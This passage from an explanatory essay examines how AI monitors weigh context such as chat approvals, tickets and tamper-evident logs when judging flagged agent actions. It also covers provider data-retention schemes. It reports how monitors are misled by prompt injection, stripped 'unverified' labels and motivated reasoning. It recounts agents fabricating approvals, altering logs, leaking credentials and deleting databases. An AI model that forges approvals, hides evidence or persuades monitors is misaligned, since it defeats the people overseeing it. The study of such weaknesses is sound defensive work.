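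Redaction removes sensitive details before the monitor reads a message. AiNews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes a model with downloadable weights that finds and masks names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. However, masking names can hide whether an approval counts, because that depends on who gave it. Replacing each name with a role, such as "database owner", preserves most of that information but still identifies the person to anyone who knows the team. Masking names also doesn't protect privacy when the subject of a message is itself sensitive, such as a complaint about the only manager in a small office. A filter strict enough to remove such messages would also remove some of the explanations that a monitor needs.

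Deleting chat logs quickly limits how much an attacker or a curious manager can find, but it also destroys evidence of problems that emerge slowly. A 30-day limit would have erased any messages about OpenAI's late-May sightings before responders needed them on July 5. It would also have erased the record of the false police tip long before Anthropic found it. A company can keep a short finding, such as "agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages", and delete the conversation behind it. The finding then has to be right the first time, because nobody can check it against the conversation.

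Finally, a company can give the private material to reviewers who have no say over the careers of the people involved and who report only their verdict. This arrangement would be more credible if the company banned using the results in discipline and let staff representatives inspect a log of every search. However, these reviewers know less about the team's work. An engineer who sits next to the owner of a database table may know at once which table she meant by "the old one", while a reviewer in another department has to ask, which reveals the investigation.

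These designs can be combined. For most companies, the best place to start is probably to search chat logs only after a flag, and only for the relevant people and dates. This avoids most of the exposure and still lets a reviewer read the original words when the answer is unclear. No published experiment seems to have measured how much accuracy a monitor loses under any of these designs.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle their customers' data

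AI companies have faced a version of this problem on a larger scale. They want to detect misuse of their models, but many business customers do not want them to keep any data. The schemes below cover customers' inputs to AI models and the models' outputs rather than staff chat, but they use several of the same designs.

Many regulated businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider's software checks each request and then discards it. Checking requests one at a time works badly when the danger is spread over many of them. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, an OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. An attacker may also send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request until one works.

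Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its staff cannot read them by default. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that flagged content can be kept for up to two years and that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of the 30-day requirement.

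In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it in its own records and can choose to share the content, for instance to appeal a decision. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to check because the law requires it to report them.

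OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now cites one. The documentation also describes two alternatives to "zero retention." For particular customers and models, OpenAI can require Private Retention, which keeps encrypted content on its infrastructure and allows no human review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI can instead require Safety Retention, which lets its staff read content that its classifiers have flagged. It must notify affected customers in writing.

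Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. It opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials, and create a "Safety Case" when they find something. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service.

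| Scheme | Who holds the data | What the provider's staff can see | Who investigates a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Flagged content, through approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No prompts or responses | The customer, which reports back |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Category and severity of the alert | The customer, which may share content |
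| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No content unless the law requires it | The customer |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | Flagged content | OpenAI |

The two companies' newer systems are much alike, although the companies looked far apart in August. Both systems leave the data with the customer, let software read it and send any flags to the customer's own staff. Sending flags to the customer's staff may be the most useful step for judging whether a deviation matters. If an agent at a bank starts probing the bank's network, the bank's security team can find out whether someone had scheduled a test, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have only the transcript.

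Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns that under this arrangement the customer now has to staff the alert queue, which could be a heavy burden if most flags are harmless. The arrangement also works poorly when the customer is misusing the model, since a dishonest company will not investigate itself. OpenAI can still act on an alert's category and severity, but it has to decide whether to cut off a customer without seeing what the customer did. Each customer also sees only its own flags. Pogorelec mentions an attack that targeted roughly 50 organizations, and a provider that cannot read the content may find it harder to recognize 50 flags as one operation.

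Customers also have to trust the software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that a promise that employees cannot see the data does not cover the company's systems, because the scanning software has to decrypt and read it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets the hardware prove to an outsider which program is running. These methods can show that the approved scanner is reading the data, but someone still has to check what that scanner sends out, and check again after every update. Tetali lists updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

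If a company's monitor runs on one of these models and searches staff chat for an approval, the messages it finds become part of a prompt. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, Anthropic or the cloud provider would keep the note about the hospital for a month. Under the newer schemes, the company would keep a copy in its own storage, and that copy could remain even if the table's owner deleted her message that evening.

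## How can the context itself mislead a monitor?

A monitor that finds the message "Fine to drop the old customer table" still has to decide how much to trust it. The table's owner may have made an honest mistake, such as meaning a different table, or she may have changed her mind an hour later. The agent that deleted the table may have given a biased account, quoting the message in a summary of its own work but leaving out her doubts. Or somebody may have written the message to deceive the monitor into accepting the deletion.

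The right remedy depends on why the context is misleading. More up-to-date records fix many honest errors, but they do little about an agent that describes its own conduct too favorably. Deceivers also adapt to the monitor, and they have more reason to fake a certain kind of message once the monitor starts to trust it.

### What an approval message is worth

Suppose an approval message turns up in 90% of legitimate deletions and in 1% of illegitimate ones, perhaps because owners occasionally approve the wrong table. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, gives the value of finding one:

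odds of legitimacy afterward = odds before × (share of legitimate cases with the message / share of illegitimate cases with it)

The message multiplies the odds that the deletion was legitimate by 90. If the chance was 50% before the message, it rises to about 99%.

Now suppose the agent can post in the channel the monitor checks. An agent that wants its deletion cleared can post the message itself whenever it is missing, so the message may appear in 90% of illegitimate cases too. The multiplier is then 90 / 90, or 1, and the chance stays at 50%. The same wording can therefore carry different weight depending on the message's provenance, meaning where it came from and who could have written or changed it.

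The share of illegitimate deletions with a recorded approval has the larger effect on the multiplier. If staff recorded approvals for 99% of legitimate deletions, the multiplier would rise only from 90 to 99. If restricting who could record an approval reduced the share of illegitimate deletions with one from 1% to 0.1%, the multiplier would rise to 900.

Multipliers can also mislead when a monitor combines them. A ticket and a chat message that each have a multiplier of 90 would have a combined multiplier of 8,100 if they were independent, but only 90 if someone copied the chat message into the ticket. The name on a message may not show who wrote it, because many agents work through their user's account. An estimate such as 1% can also go out of date as soon as people learn that the monitor relies on these messages.

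### Missing rules and lost caveats

An unwritten rule can mislead a monitor as badly as a false message. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which approve or block an agent's actions before they run. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that colleagues' files are off limits. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves the action.

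The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope, and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. Using stronger models did not reliably help. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer of the permitted ones. This improvement is close to a best case, because the researchers derived the sentence from the answer key, and the tasks were ambiguous by design.

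Context can also lose its caveats before it reaches the monitor. In many systems, one model summarizes an agent's work, another compresses the summary for storage, and the monitor reads the compressed version. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when a claim that an action is authorized loses its "unverified" label. The actions, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, needed real permission. Without the label, the approval rate rose from 5% to 60% with one small open model as the monitor and from 9% to 98% with another.

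The label can disappear without an attacker. Models that compressed notes for storage lost the label's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. After a claim passed through both a summarizer and a compressor, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the label was intact. Most of the models were small and fairly old, but the approval rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer hosted model, also rose from 6% to 98% when the label was removed.

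The label also led the same three monitors to reject between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests, when they had rejected none without it. It made them more cautious about everything, which is much less useful than being able to tell verified permission from unverified permission.

### Accounts by the party being judged

People and agents explaining their own conduct have a reason to make it look good. The user who ordered the cleanup may sincerely remember the request as clearer than it was. An agent may even invent the approval, as one did in the coding sessions that Transluce studied.

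A model's reasoning can be biased without being dishonest. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model to prefer certain choices, such as risky ones, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and produced more reasoning to justify it. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and point out that it can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still mislead a reader, so a monitor that looks only for dishonesty would miss it.

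In some cases, a small monitor recognized a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A more capable monitor made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, but companies often use small models as monitors because they are cheap and fast. Greater capability may not fully solve the problem either, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw a much stronger model adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

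Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* sensibly suggests letting AI auditors change a verdict when the agent supplies new evidence, but not when it merely describes the same situation again. A new description multiplies the odds by about 1, so it barely changes them. A ticket number that the monitor can look up may change them much more.

### Prompt injection and false alarms

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an AI system will read it, so that the system treats it as an instruction. It can affect a monitor as well as an agent, because both are language models and may read the same files and messages. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases where OpenAI's Auto-review could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved.

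Outside tests give some idea of how much a monitor helps. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. According to Anthropic, 19% of the attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review on. (OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.) None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's own monitor on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the low rate is mostly due to the models themselves.

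Misleading context can also make a monitor stop legitimate work. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) studies authorized actions that depend on outside information. For example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The tool's output influences the payment, but the user still chose who gets the money. In the unauthorized version, the agent pays somebody else.

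They tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that reasons about the outside text that influenced an action, on 24 authorized actions and 24 matching unauthorized ones.

| Outside text | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged | A flag multiplies the odds that the action is unauthorized by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 5.25 |
| Conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 1 |

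When the text conflicted, the monitor missed no violations, but only because it flagged everything, which made its flags worthless. A company that counted only missed violations would conclude that the monitor had improved. Some extra suspicion is reasonable when a document contradicts the user, as Ahad and colleagues accept. But if conflicting text is enough to block an action, anyone who can add text to the agent's sources can stop its work without getting any harmful action approved. The test used one fixed conflicting instruction, so other text might have a weaker or stronger effect.

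Monitoring can greatly reduce the useful work an agent completes. In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 60% to 28%. The agent completed two fewer tasks for every attack prevented, so using the monitor is worthwhile only if an attack does more than twice the harm of a failed task. A company whose agents rarely face attacks would have fewer to prevent, though the monitor might also interfere less.

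An agent can try something else after an action is blocked. When Ahad and colleagues ran a different defense, AttriGuard, on live tasks with conflicting text, it blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized actions, and in all nine cases the agent failed to produce the result the user intended.

### Labels, lookups and evidence

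Labeling each piece of context with who supplied it may not be enough to keep a monitor from being misled. When Hu replaced "unverified" with "requester-reported", one monitor approved 87% of the risky actions instead of 16%. Instructing monitors to accept only verified authorization worked for some models, but another began refusing many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, so that no summary can reword it. Hu has not built such a system, but the idea is simple and follows long-standing practice in computer security.

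Looking the fact up is better still. If the monitor opens the ticket itself, it relies on the agent's report only to know where to look.

Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a safety organization, suggests how much looked-up facts can help a monitor. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved its monitor, mainly by giving it facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The share of attacks the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

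A good model can already interpret a trustworthy record. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave eight systems the same operations with different permission records, such as an active delegation in one case and a revoked one in another. Two systems judged all 160 cases correctly, but another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. On a larger set of requests, giving a second model a veto removed the best system's only wrong approval but also blocked 171 legitimate requests.

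Chat is full of instructions, so a monitor needs one more precaution when reading it. It should treat a message as evidence that a certain account posted certain words at a certain time, never as an order. "Close this flag, it's fine" may be good evidence of what the database's owner thinks, but the monitor still has to decide whether to close the flag. Language models don't reliably separate evidence from instructions, so the two-model split from the payment experiments could help here too. The first model would read the messages and fill in only fixed fields, such as the approver, the target and the time. It can still make mistakes, but a message would have little room to pass instructions to the model that judges the case.

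### Records the agent cannot alter

All of these checks assume that the record is intact. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks records by how well they resist tampering. Records that anyone with access can change unnoticed rank lowest. Append-only records, which a system can add to but not delete from, rank higher. A hash-chained record links each entry to the previous one with a digital fingerprint, so changing one entry breaks the later links. A signed record also lets an outsider verify it without trusting the company's own system. In the paper's tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

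A signed record shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but the entry may have been false from the start. If the agent can write to the approvals log, it can record an approval that nobody gave, and the signature will only preserve that false entry. The agent therefore should not control the system that records its actions or the one that records approvals. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to modify local logs, although those logs were not the authoritative record. The paper's researchers kept their own agents' records outside the agents' reach.

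Secure records also make occasional audits more effective. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyze an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how hard to hide it. In a simplified version, let g be what the agent gains from the violation, a the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit finds evidence despite the concealment, and S the penalty. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

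a > g / (d × S).

If the gain is 1 point, the penalty is 100 and half of the evidence survives, auditing slightly more than 2% of cases is enough to deter the agent. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. An AI developer can set such penalties because it writes the agent's training objective. But if the agent can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty or number of audits will deter it.

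Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives, the agent cannot learn in advance whether it faces an audit, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. They argue that in the Hugging Face incident, evidence of the main violation survived, but the penalty was too small because the agents expected at worst to be disqualified from tasks that they mostly could not solve honestly. The grading method was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it.

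In the model, more auditing leads agents that still break the rules to hide it better, so the share of violators caught can fall. If a monitor finds fewer violations after auditing increases, agents may therefore be breaking the rules less or hiding it better. The analysis is theoretical and assumes that agents understand the rules and respond to penalties, so it offers little help with an agent that mistakes a live table for a test one.

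### Withholding the agent's explanations

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which works from the user's messages and the agent's commands, is the best-documented monitor that ignores what the agent writes about itself. Routine steps such as reading files run without a check. Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's tools, because hostile text usually enters through them. A separate scan looks for prompt injection in those results and warns the agent. (For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, the classifier is meant to refuse whatever the context.)

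The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, it evaluates the same material again, this time with reasoning.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions allowed (52 real actions) | Data theft allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

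The second stage removes most of the false alarms but causes more misses. With a 0.4% chance of wrongly blocking each action, a session with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. Each block usually causes little disruption, because the agent is told the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system escalates to the user.

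In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Careful engineers would probably do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Auto mode did much worse on ambiguous requests. In a test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones.

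The main objection to withholding an agent's explanations from a monitor is that explanations also clear innocent actions. An agent that deletes a table may have just confirmed that a script rebuilds it every night, but a monitor that sees only the delete command has no reason to check for that script. OpenAI chose not to withhold this context in Auto-review, where the reviewer typically sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, according to the company's documentation.

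Yang and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When they gave a range of models the tool results and current facts about each target, wrongly blocked actions fell from 25% to 16%, while missed violations hardly changed overall. Tool results also helped catch violations once the permitted scope was explicit. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, and an earlier tool result shows whose job it is. The models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4% with them.

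These experiments added tool results rather than the agent's explanations, and monitors should treat the two differently. A result straight from the job scheduler is a record the agent didn't write, but a web page may contain anything. Anthropic removed the agent's messages and all tool results together, so its tests cannot show which caused the harm.

A monitor could get much of the benefit of an agent's explanation by first judging the action without it. If it would block the action, it could then search the explanation for claims it can check, such as the name of a script that rebuilds the affected table. It would clear the action only if the script exists and does what the agent described. This would delay an innocent agent by a few seconds, but it would prevent an agent from getting an action cleared through persuasion alone.

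## How should a monitor turn context into a decision?

Once a monitor has found trustworthy facts, it has to choose whether to close the flag, ask someone, undo the action or stop the agent. The organization has to decide in advance which actions context can excuse, which records the monitor should fetch, whom it should ask and what happens when nobody answers. Companies already use parts of such a procedure and researchers have tested other parts, but nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure.

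| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Apply fixed rules before any judgment | In use |
| Let a cheap check choose which actions a second AI examines | Tested on recorded agent sessions |
| Have the second reviewer fetch the organization's records | Proposal |
| Ask the user whether the agent did what they intended | In use, no published accuracy figures |
| Pause severe cases that nobody can explain in time | In use, no published results |
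| Make one reviewer responsible for the outcome | Tested in teams of AI agents, but not for monitoring |
| Record the reason for each decision | Prototypes exist |
| Recheck a sample of dismissed flags | Proposal |
| Test the monitor on pairs of cases that differ in one fact | Tested for payments and permissions, not for severity |

### Which actions can context excuse?

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every action before it runs. It sorts actions into four main classes by how much context can change the decision.

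| Class | Usual rule | Example | What context can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Block | Deleting a production database | Nothing |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Emailing an outsider just after reading customers' personal data | Block the action |
| Context-dependent allow | Block | Deleting records after the user said "clean up my test data" | Permit the action, or send it to a person for approval |
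| Context-dependent defer | Either | Changing credentials outside the maintenance window after a vague request | Too little to settle the matter, so the action waits |

A forbidden action stays forbidden even if a message claims that the chief executive urgently needs it. For the other classes, the software can also change an action before letting it run. A company could use this to replace a deletion with a rename, which frees the table's name for the demo and leaves the data intact. This may take less work than finding out whether the deletion would be safe.

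The context in AARM is mostly the session: the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the data it has read. This is too narrow for the deleted table, because deleting it fits the user's request to clean up the database, and software that checked only the session could well allow it. Even in Errico's example, the session may not show whether the "test data" is test data or belongs to the user.

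AARM also recommends measuring how far an action has drifted from the request by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing them. But deleting a live customer table would probably score about the same as deleting a demo one.

A more useful part of the specification requires an action to wait when a rule depends on a fact the software does not have yet. For example, a company could permit a deletion only if the deployment configuration shows a test system, and the deletion would wait until the software had checked the configuration. Later actions that depend on the deletion would also wait, while unrelated work continued. Errico gives no test results and lists fatigue from too many approvals and deferrals as an open problem.

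### Fetching records only after a flag

Fetching every relevant record for every action would take far too many lookups. In a staged design, a first check that uses little compute examines each action, and a second reviewer fetches records only for the actions that the first check flags.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a pipeline with the same basic structure. Simple rules check each action before it runs. Some rules match a single action, and others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent activity, then classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the pipeline flags the session, blocks the action and shuts down the agent.

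The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same model that did the auditing, produce the final rules. Over five rounds, it revised the rules and the auditor's instructions using examples of missed attacks and false alarms. The researchers kept a revision only if it improved a score that rewarded catching unsafe sessions and penalized false alarms and cost. They then tested the pipeline on 149 recorded sessions of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

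| What the auditor examined | Unsafe sessions caught | Safe sessions flagged | Audits per session | Tokens per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions chosen by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The pipeline used 69% fewer tokens than the full audit but missed seven more unsafe sessions. The lower false-alarm rate is less certain because it is based on a difference of only four false alarms, four instead of eight, among 68 safe sessions. On a separate validation set, the revised pipeline wrongly flagged eight of 33 safe sessions, twice as many as the original rules did. If only one session in 1,000 mattered, about 1.2% of the pipeline's flags would be correct, even at the rate of four false alarms in 68 safe sessions.

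The catch rate also depends on whether refusals count as detections. The model provider's safety system sometimes refused to process an audit, and the researchers treated each refusal as a detection. Without those detections, the pipeline might have caught as few as 55.6% of the unsafe sessions. One refusal disappeared when the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots. A company may reasonably treat a refusal as a reason to look closer, but a refusal doesn't show that the auditor understood the case.

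A first check that uses little compute also limits the later steps, which cover only the actions it flags. The full audit caught ten unsafe sessions that the pipeline missed, and in five of them the rules had skipped the crucial action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by number, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. Even perfect company records would not have helped in these cases, because the pipeline would never have looked them up.

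The auditor in this study had no company records. In two further simulations, the pipeline caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless sessions. But the harmless sessions contained no legitimate sensitive operations, so the simulations did not test whether the pipeline recognizes a benign trigger.

A reviewer that fetches records should probably start with the one that is easiest to check and could change its response. For the deleted table, that is the deployment configuration. If the table held only invented customers that a script can recreate, the reviewer can close the case without reading any chat messages. It can stop fetching records as soon as none of the remaining ones could change its response.

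### Asking the person who knows

OpenAI has designed its products to ask the user a question. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the conversation.

The user can then open the findings and compare them with what they wanted and what the agent did. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it should continue. If they believe the agent followed their instructions safely, they can often let it continue.

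The documentation lists several limits. A flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. An action may be complete before the monitor detects it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. An alert can report a successful block without confirming that the agent stopped. Some alerts, including some for customers with zero data retention, give no reason, so the user has to review all of the agent's work without knowing what triggered the alert.

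A user is the best source on what they meant, but someone else often knows more about what the action did. In the deleted-table case, the user would approve the cleanup without knowing about the live data. The table's owner is more likely to know, so the monitor should ask her a specific question, such as "Did you approve deleting this table from the live database?" If it asked only "Was this cleanup OK?", she could easily say yes without noticing the problem.

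OpenAI can also send alerts to software the customer runs, with identifiers for finding the affected work. The customer could use these identifiers to look up the owner and write that question automatically. OpenAI has not published how often users judge the findings correctly, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the question improves decisions.

### When nobody can answer in time

The organization needs a default decision for when the owner doesn't reply. AARM's default is to deny a deferred action when its time runs out. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its own research after the Hugging Face incident. For the most severe alerts, responders pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

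According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds. Notification and investigation together could take an hour, and an agent can do a lot in that time. On July 11, the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and its live credentials appeared on their message board 29 minutes later.

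The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue, which is sensible when the possible loss is very large. But OpenAI doesn't explain what counts as a false positive. The alert was correct in that the port sweep on June 27 did happen, but a responder who thought a hacking test explained the sweep might still have called it a false positive. The rule would work better if it required an explanation for everything the responders had found, including the message board.

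The rule also requires a severity judgment before all the context has arrived, which is difficult. On the 0-to-10 harm scale in Anthropic's research on auto mode, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A delete command could get either score, depending on where it runs. Until the monitor has that information, the cautious choice is to use the higher score, much as AARM treats unclassified data as the most sensitive kind. A company that did this for every deletion would pause a lot of harmless work.

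### What needless stops cost

Most requests for approval seem to be harmless. OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it examines. If those approvals are mostly right, a person reviewing the same actions would approve about 99 for each one they refused, and few people would stay as careful through that many requests as they were at the start.

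People also switch off tools that interrupt them too often, so OpenAI let its code reviewer miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false reports. If a stricter monitor prevented 10% more harm in every team that used it, but 15% of teams turned it off, it would prevent about 6.5% less harm overall.

Stopping a large project is far more disruptive than taking up a reviewer's time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and that OpenAI described the cost and the delays to its research as significant. OpenAI had good reason to pause, since there had been a real breach, but a company that went through the same disruption over a false alarm would probably hesitate the next time.

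A smaller, cheaper response can be worthwhile at a lower probability of harm. Under the rule p > C/L, a $2,000 response that averts a $20,000 loss is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 10%. If removing the agent's permission to delete tables would avert the same loss for $100, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

### The deleted table, from flag to verdict

Suppose the monitor flags the agent's deletion of a customer table before Friday's demo. As in the earlier example, 4.5% of such flags matter. The database keeps deleted tables for 48 hours, and the agent has more tables on its list. The figures are illustrative.

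The monitor has two responses to consider:

- **Ask the owner.** This costs $50. If the deletion was a mistake, the team can restore the table in time and avert a loss of $50,000. Asking is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%.
- **Pause the agent until she answers.** This costs another $2,000, because work on the demo slips. If the agent has misunderstood its job, the pause averts a further $20,000 in damage to other tables. It is worthwhile above 10%.

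The monitor looks up the configuration at the time of the deletion and finds that the table was in the live database. Suppose 60% of the flagged deletions that matter involve a table in the live database, compared with 3% of the rest. The finding then multiplies the odds that the deletion matters by 20, which raises the probability from 4.5% to 49%. The monitor should pause the agent unless an approval explains the deletion.

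In one version of the case, the monitor checks the ticket system and finds a ticket, signed by the owner before the deletion, that names this exact table on this server. Agents cannot record approvals in that system. The ticket therefore divides the odds by 90, like the approval in the earlier example that an agent can't forge, and the probability falls to about 1%. Pausing the agent would avert only about $210 of loss on average, far less than the pause would cost. But closing the flag would leave an expected loss of about $520, so it is still worth spending $50 to ask the owner. The monitor messages the owner and lets the agent keep working.

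In the other version, there is no ticket, only the owner's chat message: "Fine to drop the old customer table." The agent can't post in that channel, so it didn't write the message itself, but the company has two old customer tables and the owner could mean either. Suppose a message this vague appears in 45% of harmless deletions and 15% of harmful ones. It then divides the odds of harm by 3, and the probability of harm falls to 24%. A pause would cost $2,000 and prevent about $4,800 in losses on average, so the monitor pauses the agent and asks the owner which table she meant.

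| | Verified ticket | Chat message only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the flag | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| After the configuration lookup | 49% | 49% |
| After the approval | 1% | 24% |
| Expected loss if the monitor closes the flag | $520 | $12,000 |
| Verdict | Ask, and let the agent continue | Pause the agent and ask |

The owner is at the hospital until four, but she left a message to ask Priya if anything breaks. The monitor can send Priya the question without mentioning why the owner is away. If neither of them answers before the 48 hours are up, someone should restore the table. Restoring it might cost $100 in storage and repeated work, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.2%, and both versions are well above that.

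The verdict with the ticket is fairly robust, because a pause would be worthwhile only if the ticket were less than a tenth as strong as assumed. The verdict with the chat message depends much more on the assumed strength of the message. If the message divided the odds by 10 instead of 3, the probability would be 8.7% and the agent could continue. If the agent could post in the channel, the message might not count as evidence, and the probability would stay at 49%. Nobody has measured how often messages like this one accompany mistaken deletions, so a company would have to estimate the figure from its own closed cases.

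### Fixed rules or discretion?

These estimates are fragile, which is a good reason to use fixed rules. A rule that agents may never delete a production database needs no probabilities, takes almost no work to check and involves no judge that an attacker could persuade. Companies can also enforce it where an agent has little chance of getting around it. Errico explains that software in the core of the operating system is the hardest kind to bypass, but it detects only basic operations such as opening a file, so it can't determine what the user intended.

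A ban can be cheap even when it blocks legitimate work. Suppose a company has good reason to delete a production database ten times a year, and having a person do it instead of an AI agent costs $200 each time. The ban then costs $2,000 a year, and pays for itself if it prevents one $50,000 loss every 25 years.

The main advantages of discretion are that a monitor can let through the many deviations that have an innocent explanation and can recognize harm that takes an unexpected form. AARM's sample rule looks for the command "DROP DATABASE" in a query. It would have missed the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, which sent a deletion request to the hosting company's programming interface. A rule can describe the result instead of the command, as in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which covers destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. But a person or model then has to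 judge whether the risk is significant.

That judgment can fail when the monitor lacks information. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that its classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the classifier has too little information about the environment. A company would most want a fixed rule in these situations.

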